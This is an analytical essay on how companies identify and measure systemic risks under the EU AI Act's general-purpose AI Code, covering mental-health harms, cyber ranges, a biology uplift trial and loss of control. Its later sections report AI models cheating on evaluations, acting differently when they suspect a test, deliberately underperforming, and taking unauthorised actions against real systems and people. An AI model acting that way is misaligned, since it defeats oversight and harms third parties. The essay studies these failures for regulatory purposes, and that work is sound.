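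*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses more definite criteria to decide when the structure of a market counts as a systemic risk, for instance when everyone depends on a few model providers. Among other conditions, the risk must be capable of impairing all or part of a sector, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy, and it must arise from general-purpose AI rather than from market structure at large. A company could use similar conditions to assess the economic side of "concentration of power". Two assessors might still disagree about which consequences are serious, but they would be judging effects on the same sector.

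### What depends on the decision

For each identified risk, the company must run model evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", model how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. It must also set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, apply them with a safety margin, and proceed with the model only if the risk meets them. None of this applies to a candidate risk the company has rejected.

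The company that would have to do the work therefore also decides whether any is needed. Carey (2025) argued in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this kind of delegation would narrow the Act's coverage to risks that developers can quantify and model technically. Carey's evidence was the treatment of fundamental rights in the third draft of the Code, and the final version is somewhat better on this point. Measurability is not one of the nine characteristics, so being hard to measure is not in itself a reason to reject a risk. But the company knows that any risk it identifies will need evaluations, and it may not have a good one for some social harms, which could make even a well-meaning company hesitate to identify them.

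The order of the steps causes a further problem. A company may need to test an advanced model to find out whether it makes some harm more likely, but the duty to test for that harm only begins once the company has identified it as a risk. Companies test for cyber offence anyway. For a harm outside the four, "we found no evidence" may only mean that nobody tested for it. The precautionary principle in the Code's recitals counts against treating missing evidence as reassurance, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough.

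A company may also have to reconsider a risk that it has rejected. Signatories must report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute points out in a 2026 guide to AI therapy under the Act that these include serious harm to a person's mental health. The company must consider these incidents the next time it compiles its list of candidate risks. This works only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the model, which is more likely for a suicide after months of recorded conversations than for a gradual loss of friends.

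The company must describe its identification process in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The Code does not explicitly require the company to list rejected candidates with reasons. The AI Office could argue that such a list is required anyway, because the report must contain any information relevant to understanding the results, and the items the Code lists are only a minimum. If a company recorded which essential characteristic each rejected candidate lacked, the AI Office could dispute specific rejections. It would be much harder to challenge a statement that the company had considered all five types of risk.

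### An example: emotional reliance on chatbots

One example is harm to public mental health from emotional reliance on chatbots. Suppose a leading company expects to offer a new model in a chatbot with 50 million users in the EU. Some of them will talk to it every evening about their problems, come to depend on it, and withdraw from other people or put off seeing a doctor. Two honest, well-informed assessors at the company have to decide whether this risk is systemic.

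They should have no trouble listing it as a candidate, since public mental health is one of the twelve examples. They would probably also agree on several sources, including the model's ability to persuade, its number of users, and people's use of a general chatbot in place of a therapist. The Future of Life Institute writes that systemic risks "may include" risks to public mental health, which leaves the decision open.

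The company probably can't avoid the filter by classifying the harm as harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and a person can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone using a strategy to cause it.

The assessors could then disagree about most of the contributing characteristics:

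| Contributing characteristic | Reason to say yes | Reason to say no |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Better models hold longer and more convincing conversations | Better models may also recognise a crisis sooner |
| Grows with reach | More users means more people at risk | Hardly any |
| Materialises quickly | One update changes the chatbot for everyone | Dependence takes weeks or months |
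| Triggers other harms | Isolation can affect families and work | These effects may stay small and local |
| Hard to reverse | Suicide is permanent | Many people could recover with help |
| A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | One company's training decisions affect millions | The harm comes from many separate conversations |

One assessor could reasonably tick all six, and the other could reasonably tick only "reach". The Code doesn't weight the six, so neither count settles the matter, and the assessors have to turn to the essential characteristics.

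Spread across the value chain is the easiest of these. Other companies can build companion apps on the model, so the same behaviour could appear in many products. The Code's recitals say that an assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, software that others may integrate the model into. That would cover foreseeable companion apps, even if the sceptical assessor objects that the companies building them choose the chatbot's personality and memory.

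The impact on the Union market is harder to assess. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a narrow reading, on which only economic or commercial effects count, and a broader one, on which the protection of fundamental rights is part of what defines the Union market. They prefer the broader reading but concede that the wording isn't conclusive. On the narrow reading, the assessors would need to estimate the cost of the harm. If 1 in 1,000 of the 50 million users needed treatment at €2,000 each, treatment would cost €100 million, and at 1 in 100 it would cost €1 billion. The Act doesn't specify whether either sum is significant.

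### Is the harm "specific to high-impact capabilities"?

The assessors' main disagreement is likely to be about this condition. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs called it the "core component" of the Act's definition in their statement on the final chapter. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it:

- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of harm at all. Emotional reliance would fail, because people can also become attached to older chatbots.
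- Older models may pose the same kind of harm, but the combination of probability and severity is significantly higher in the most advanced ones. Emotional reliance might pass, depending on the evidence.
- The capability behind the harm is present in the most advanced models, even if ordinary models have it too. Emotional reliance would pass easily, since the ability to produce text would be enough.

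The drafters of the Code can't have intended the strictest reading, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and the Code still treats cyber offence as systemic. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation but conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities go beyond generic abilities such as writing text.

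That seems to be the best reading of the Act, though the Code fits it imperfectly. If every systemic risk had to be higher in more capable models, there would be little point in listing growth with capabilities as a separate, merely contributing characteristic. This slightly favours the most generous reading, unless the drafters repeated themselves.

The two assessors could agree to compare risk levels and still disagree. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge, three traits make AI companions comforting and also make people prone to depend on them: constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall. Emotional mimicry plausibly improves as models become more capable. Recall depends partly on how much text the model can handle and partly on a memory feature that any developer could add. Constant availability requires no advanced capability. The first assessor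 could argue that mimicry and recall together make a new model much more absorbing, and the second that a mediocre model with a good memory feature would cause most of the same harm.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) attributes chatbot harms to the underlying language models and to design features, whether or not a company markets its chatbot as a companion. Attributing harms to the language models supports assessing the risk in the model itself, but the role of design features suggests that much of the risk belongs to the product, and a company can add the same features to an older model.

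Recital 111 of the Act does not settle the question either. In the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which favours the sceptic, but the same sentence supports the other side by also putting a model in the systemic-risk class if it has a significant impact on the market "due to its reach". Neither assessor should rely on the recital heavily, because it is about which models belong in that class, and the company already knows that its model does.

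They may even disagree about what to compare. Suppose that an older chatbot has 5 million users and harms 2 in every 1,000, or 10,000 people. The new one is better at recognising distress and harms only 1 in 1,000, but with 50 million users that makes 50,000 people. The risk to each user has halved while the total harm has grown fivefold. An assessor who compares the risk per user would reject the candidate. One who compares total harm could accept it, especially if people chose the new chatbot because it is more capable. The Act defines risk by probability and severity but doesn't specify whether to count them per person or for the whole population. (These figures are invented, and before release the company would have to guess them.)

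The sceptic cannot answer this by pointing to other rules. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply. The Future of Life Institute notes that the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, and that its high-risk rules could cover a therapy chatbot if it counts as a medical device. But those high-risk rules will apply only from August 2028, and a general chatbot may have no medical purpose. Measure 2.1 also does not make coverage by other laws a ground for rejection, although the drafters had given it as a reason for shortening the list in March 2025.

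The case for identifying the risk seems stronger than the case for rejecting it at this company. The drafters chose public mental health as an example, which would make little sense if no such risk could pass the filter, and signatories to the Code are supposed to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith. The case would be much weaker for an equally capable model sold almost entirely to programmers. But the company with the popular chatbot could still defend rejecting the risk, particularly if it had tested older models and found no clear difference.

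### Ambiguity, incentives and official guidance

If two honest assessors can reach different answers, a company can choose the cheaper one. Theodoros Karathanasis, a researcher in Grenoble, asked in a 2025 paper whether providers would exploit the ambiguity of the legal definition. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, Karathanasis criticises the repetitive wording of Article 3(65), which uses "high-impact" for a model's capabilities and "significant impact" for the effect on the market. The similar terms make it easy to confuse the origin of a risk with the extent of its effects.

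Karathanasis checked the Code's categories as they then stood against five factors: market impact, societal impact, the two combined, propagation, and how much the risk depends on context. The worry was that a provider could argue that a risk is significant but not "systemic", or that it doesn't fit neatly into any category. The final Code, which came out after the paper, has largely dealt with the second argument, because almost any serious harm fits one of the five types. A company could still argue that a harm is serious but not systemic, and it would do so at the filter. This is a warning about incentives, not evidence that any company has made the argument. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar worry in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that extensive discretion for providers could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

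Hacker and colleagues doubt that the filter will do much to address harms outside the four. They call Measure 2.1 an indirect route and are unsure whether providers and the AI Office will use it in practice for discrimination, false information or environmental damage.

Official guidance has helped companies more with analysing risks than with deciding whether they are systemic. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission refers to five of the 37 sources: autonomous operation, long-term planning, access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI. A company can use this to see which sources to examine, though the Commission calls its views on agents "preliminary". A comparable answer on emotional reliance could name the relevant sources, but the company would still have to decide whether the resulting risk was systemic.

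Data on actual use may help more with the mental-health example. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed such data with the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a presentation on how analysing a model's use after release can help assess systemic risk. A company could check how many people have long personal conversations with its chatbot every day, and whether a new model increases that number. It would have these data only after the first decision, but it could start with figures from an earlier model.

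The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a "dual-trigger" framework that is closer to a decision rule. It combines triggers based on capabilities with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful behaviour. The framework could make the filter more consistent where good benchmarks exist, but the centre says safety benchmarks are still being developed, with initiatives emerging for categories such as cyber offence. If companies used the rule too early, they might reject emotional reliance as a risk only because nobody had yet built a benchmark for it.

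Legal commentary doesn't settle the question either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the work as the first scholarly commentary devoted to these rules. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and the commentary sets out the best arguments on each side. A company can use it to check whether its reading is defensible, but several readings may be. The AI Office could reduce their number by publishing worked examples, including ones in which a candidate fails. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had asked the Office for continuing guidance on how to comply.

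### Writing the scenarios

Once a company has its final list of risks, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each one, including the four specified risks. A scenario describes how the risk might materialise, and the company decides how many scenarios are needed and how detailed they should be.

In a cyber scenario, a small criminal group with little expertise might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write a working exploit with its help, and shut down several hospitals. An evaluator can see from this scenario which steps to test.

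For emotional reliance, the scenario might begin with a lonely student who talks to the chatbot every night. The chatbot agrees with the student's increasingly hopeless remarks and rarely suggests talking to anyone else, and after three months the student has stopped seeing friends. An evaluator can test whether the model keeps agreeing over a long conversation and whether it mentions other help. Withdrawal from friends over three months is much harder to test. The scenario also needs an estimate of how many users could end up in this position, because a single case doesn't establish a systemic risk.

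Writing a scenario would also help with the filter. At each stage of the scenario, the two assessors could ask whether an older model would have behaved the same way, which is easier to answer than whether harm to mental health is "specific to high-impact capabilities". But the Code requires scenarios only for risks that the company has already identified, so a company can reject a candidate risk without ever describing how the harm would happen.

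Scenarios also matter when the company releases its next model. For a given risk, the company may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and then need not give outside evaluators access to it for monitoring that risk. The conditions include that the company foresees no materially different scenario, and that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and has no known features that would materially increase the risk. If the original scenario says only that "the chatbot harms users' mental health", almost no later model will seem to need a different scenario. If it specifies text conversations and a short memory, it would be much clearer that a new model with a realistic voice and months of recall needs to be examined again.

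## Measuring risks that depend on what a model can do

Once a company has written its scenarios, it has to find out whether its model could do what they describe. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires model evaluations for this, which test what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control depend heavily on the model itself, so tests before release should be most informative for these risks. Harmful manipulation, the remaining specified risk, depends more on the audience and the setting.

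### From a test score to a harm

Several steps separate a test score from a harm. In the scenario where a small criminal group uses a model to attack hospitals, the steps are:

- Task performance: the model exploits 8 of the 10 software flaws in a test.
- Capability: it can exploit flaws of this kind in general, including in software that the evaluators never gave it.
- Help to a real actor: the group gets further with the model than it would with a search engine, an older model or a hired hacker.
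- Harm: the group carries out the attack, the hospitals' defences fail, and patients go without treatment.

A benchmark measures task performance. Longer exercises, such as an attack on a whole simulated network, give better evidence of capability because the model has to combine many skills and recover from mistakes. To measure how much a model helps a real actor, researchers need a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Only incident reports and monitoring after release provide direct evidence of harm. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that results from controlled tests are not an assessment of real-world risk, and this disclaimer applies to most model evaluations.

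The Code covers every step, but it becomes less exact towards the end. For the required estimate of probability and severity, Samwald and colleagues accept a rating such as "moderate". They are stricter about the tests themselves, which must meet three standards:

- Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test. A company can support this with large enough samples, enough statistical power to detect a real effect, and checks that the test questions weren't in the training data.
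- External validity: the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest of these to show. Under the Code, a company may show it by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This helps the AI Office judge the test, but doesn't establish how much the differences matter.

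The Code also requires strong elicitation, which is technical work to bring out everything a model can do. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who misuse the model in the company's scenario, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, at least 20 business days for most risks, and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

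A model's score on a capability test can depend considerably on how much computing the test allows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the field appears to advance. A company that tests with a small computing budget may therefore report a low score for a model that could do much more for a patient attacker.

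Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Cyber offence

Evaluators have made the most progress on cyber offence. One way they test it is with a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

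Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
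|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Under the Code, companies are to think of a serious criminal threat to their own models as about ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend. That budget would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at the median cost, even if a euro were worth only one dollar.

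GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, this implies with 95% confidence that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so the institute would need results from many different networks to estimate how often the model would break into companies in general.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions of the test, some of which made it easier than a real attack:

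- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as attackers with a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This meant fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
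- The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, because an attacker may find a way around them or steal the model. But a company can't use the result to judge how much risk remains with the safeguards on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested, and vets customers who want broader help with security work.

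The test had no defenders, which matters most when inferring harm from capability. The fastest run took more than five hours and a typical one took most of a day, so an alert security team would have had many chances to notice and cut off access. The test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or recover after being shut out, so it is better evidence about poorly watched networks than about well-defended ones. In the next version, the institute plans to test entry from outside separately from movement from an existing foothold, which should also show how much the setup error helped.

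The result may also understate capability. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a range every time might have solved a harder one. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts, so the gap between the models may be smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own framework. One criterion for that level is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support the rating.

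Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones, 17% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't reliably indicate what is difficult for a model. If a company set its limit at "solves hard challenges", a model might reach it while still failing most of the medium ones.

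Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets the points without showing the skill. The Code lists detailed inspection of test records as one way to support internal validity, and companies must send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in one run in ten, five random samples would have only about a 41% chance of including a run with cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for any result that a company relies on heavily.

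Evidence about actual attacks is harder to connect to a particular model. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

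These findings are compatible, because attackers may use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The NCSC said the attacks used no new weaknesses, and the tools increased the attacks' speed and scale and reduced their cost but gave attackers no new capability. It attributed the trend largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A company that releases an expensive, closely guarded model could reasonably argue that the AI Office can learn little about its product from these attacks. The argument would be weaker if the resellers were selling access to that company's model.

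### Biological weapons

It is especially uncertain how much a capable model would help someone make biological weapons, because the person has to do difficult work by hand. The leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in an actual laboratory.

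A trial in the summer of 2025 randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 people could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without technical instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

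The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, which is not a significant difference. But with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

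Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% for growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. From the pooled data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the original one, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. A modest benefit to these novices seems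 more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

The trial also helps explain why written tests can overstate how much models help people. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers, particularly on a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An expert may write a better question and recognise a wrong answer, so the same model could be more useful to someone who already knows the field. This matters because the Code's CBRN entry covers increases in the potential impact of an attack as well as lower barriers for beginners.

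Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk from the most advanced models. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial. But the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and more recent ones may give more accurate help.

Repeating the trial for each new model would be difficult. The laboratory work alone took about 40 business days, twice the minimum that the Code suggests for most evaluations, and the results appeared six months after that work ended. Developers therefore have to rate newer models using quicker tests and their own judgement. Anthropic's AI Safety Level framework, for example, includes measures to stop its models from helping with CBRN weapons, especially biological weapons, as Vanschoren (2025) notes in *The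 Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. If a developer can't rule out that its model would give serious help, it can reasonably take such precautions without proof. But these safeguards are then much stronger evidence of the developer's caution than of the size of the risk.

### Loss of control

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model might be able to ignore an instruction to stop but almost never do so. Evaluators call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity, and it is harder to measure than a capability. A single clear success shows that a model can do something, but to measure a propensity, an evaluator has to decide which situations to include and find how often the behavior occurs across many of them.

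A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks chosen for the test. In an invented example, a model ignores instructions to stop in 5% of tasks with a tight deadline, but in only 0.01% of other tasks. If 1% of its tasks have tight deadlines, it fails about 0.06% of the time overall. If half of them do, it fails about 2.5% of the time, roughly 40 times as often. Before release, the company can only guess how often each kind of task will come up, and it may not know that deadlines matter.

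A model may also behave differently when it treats a situation as a test, so a good score alone doesn't show whether it behaves well in general or only in those situations. A bad result can mislead too, for instance if the model treated the situation as fiction and would have acted more carefully in real life.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also affects comparisons between models. If a new model recognises tests more often than its predecessor, it could score better without behaving any better in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and companies must minimise the risk of a model doing this. But the Code doesn't specify how much suspicion makes a result too unreliable to use.

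Real incidents avoid some of these problems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. The AI Security Institute also discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These events show that models can exceed the limits of a task with real consequences. To calculate a failure rate, evaluators would also need to know how many comparable runs had no such incidents. Even then, the rate might not apply to ordinary office work, because the models were doing security exercises.

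In simulations, evaluators can at least count every run. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is useful evidence that the tendency can get worse from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would do the same for an ordinary customer.

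### How much a clean result rules out

A test can miss rare failures even if the model does not distinguish it from real use. Suppose evaluators run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses.

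Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper bound on the failure rate. Evaluators would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring it down to one failure in a million uses. That many trials is feasible for a short question that a computer can score, but much less so for a task that takes an agent several hours.

The calculation gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. It assumes that the trials are independent and similar to real use. If the evaluators made their 300 trials by rewording ten scenarios, the results may provide little more information than ten separate trials would, and ten trials without a failure only rule out rates above about 26%. If they chose difficult situations, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than in the test.

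The remaining uncertainty matters more when the failure is more severe. A company could accept 10,000 cases in which its model finishes a sentence after someone tells it to stop, but hardly 10,000 in which the model disables a safety system. For the worst failures, no realistic number of trials will be enough by itself, so the company also needs safeguards that limit the damage when the model fails.

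### Combining many small tests

Evaluators can test a risk more broadly by combining existing benchmarks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built the Systemic Risk Index to grade models on the Code's four specified risks. They linked 19 public benchmarks to particular harms, and those harms to the four risks, then tested 18 models on 1,188 items.

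Models may have seen public benchmarks during training, so the final score excludes the published versions of the items. Emmerson and colleagues instead used four altered versions of each item, changing features such as the wording or framing while trying to keep the harm the same. They also built an agentic version, which places the request in a simulated job with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task. The index can show either a model's average score or a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the average scores, depending on the model.

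Chance alone would produce some of that fall, even if no version were harder than the others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of responding safely to each of five versions of an item, independently of the others. Its average score would be 90, but it would respond safely to all five versions only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59, a fall of 31 points. The worst-case score is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker can try several times. It is less suitable for predicting how a model will respond to an ordinary user who asks once.

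The index measures how a model responds to harmful requests more than how useful its help would be. A weak model that agrees to everything could get a very bad CBRN score while giving advice that no one could use. Users of the index can partly correct for this by factoring in general capability with the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the weight given to capability, from 0 to 1. The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 ranks above one with 60 and 20 when capability has no weight. At equal weights, their scores are about 57 and 69, so the second model ranks higher. No weight is neutral, because the choice reflects how much someone worries about a capable model that usually behaves well compared with a weaker one that often doesn't.

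The altered items aren't always equivalent to the originals either. In a blind check, a human rater judged that 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm, so about one in six tested something else. Changes to manipulation items preserved it least often. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Readers may also take the index for a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance, though Emmerson and colleagues don't present it as one. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

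The "dual-trigger" framework that the Joint Research Centre published comes from an external study by Vanschoren, which doesn't state the Commission's position. The study also finds that the quality of benchmarks varies by risk. Vanschoren considers cyber benchmarks "quite mature", describes several efforts under way for CBRN risks, and says benchmarks for manipulation are at an early stage. He notes that many safety benchmarks cover only very specific behaviour and that tests written by AI models can be unreliable, so he also wants human experts to attack models in open-ended ways.

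He mainly argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier may still be dangerous because of its tendencies or how people use it. He also proposes to save money by reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. These ideas can conflict, because a moderately capable model with dangerous tendencies and no particular intended field could miss the tests that would reveal the problem. Running cheap safety tests on every model would reduce this danger, provided that a bad result could also trigger the expensive ones.

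### How the specified risks do on the four tests

Measured against the questions about definition, indicator, threshold and attribution, the three risks have different weaknesses:

| Test | Cyber offence | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Clear only in extreme cases |
| Indicator | Good for capability | Partial, and slow to measure in people | Weak |
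| Threshold | Set by companies | Set by companies | Set by companies, with little evidence to base it on |
| Attribution | Possible in tests, hard in real attacks | Good in a large enough trial | Fairly good in tests, but the setting matters |

The Act sets no threshold for any of these risks, and the Code lets each company set the levels of its own risk tiers. Two companies could therefore get the same result on a cyber range and reach different conclusions about whether to release a model.

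In biology, a randomised trial can show how much a model helps, because the control group shows how well people do without it. A cyber range doesn't provide this comparison. The trial by Hong and colleagues had too few successes to give strong results, but its design was suitable for measuring marginal risk. A similar trial for cyber offence, with beginners attacking a simulated network with and without a model, would test the step that Zero Energy skipped.

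Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to measure, mainly because of its definition and indicators. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. Two assessors would agree that a model nobody could turn off meets this definition, but they might disagree about an agent that exceeded its instructions once and then stopped when told to. The available indicators are rates of bad behaviour in artificial situations, and these are less trustworthy when a model identifies the situation as a likely test.

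The drafters put loss of control on the mandatory list despite these problems, which is defensible given how severe it could be. But this means the list includes a risk that is not well measured. A company that rejects a social harm only because it lacks a reliable indicator would be applying a stricter standard than the Code applies to loss of control.

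## Measuring harms that depend on use and social context

How much harm a model does through manipulation, discrimination or damage to mental health depends on who talks to it, for how long, and in which product. An evaluator who wants to measure such a harm before release has several problems at once:

- Timing: much of the harm appears only after release, and often slowly. A few weeks of testing can't show what a year of daily conversations does to someone.
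- Product and users: the same model can run a homework helper for teenagers and a companion app that remembers every secret, and the two will probably cause different harms.
- Many causes: a person who becomes depressed may have lost a job, ended a relationship and started talking to a chatbot in the same month.
- No baseline: to say that chatbots give too much bad medical advice, someone has to know how often people got bad advice from friends, search engines and doctors. Usually nobody has counted.

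### Hard to measure, or disputed

More data would help with all of these problems, but it would not settle disagreements about what the harm is. Attributing a suicide to a chatbot is hard, but people broadly agree on what a suicide is. There is less agreement on what counts as loss of human agency, an example the drafters later dropped from the Code. Suppose a man lets a chatbot plan his meals, choose his holidays and write his replies to his sister. One assessor may think he has given up some control over his life, and another that he has handed over some chores. They could still disagree after reading all his conversations with the chatbot.

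A simple check is to imagine that both assessors have all the data they want. If they would then agree, the harm is only hard to measure, and a regulator can reasonably ask companies to collect more evidence. If they would still disagree, someone has to decide what the word means before the harm can be measured. That decision is largely political, and a company's testing team is badly placed to make it.

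Manipulation has some of both problems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can examine. The extreme cases are clear enough, but a chatbot that quotes an accurate and frightening statistic about cancer could be doing either, depending on what it leaves out.

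### The model and the product around it

Industry had a more practical objection to the manipulation entry. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission of April 2025, the writers asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the selected risks. They wanted a list limited to risks that companies can assess "at the model level", and they gave three reasons:

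- Manipulation is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.
- It depends on context and on decisions about the product, because manipulative behaviour typically comes with features that companies add when they build a model into a system.
- Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

They would have kept manipulation only as a risk factor that companies are encouraged to consider.

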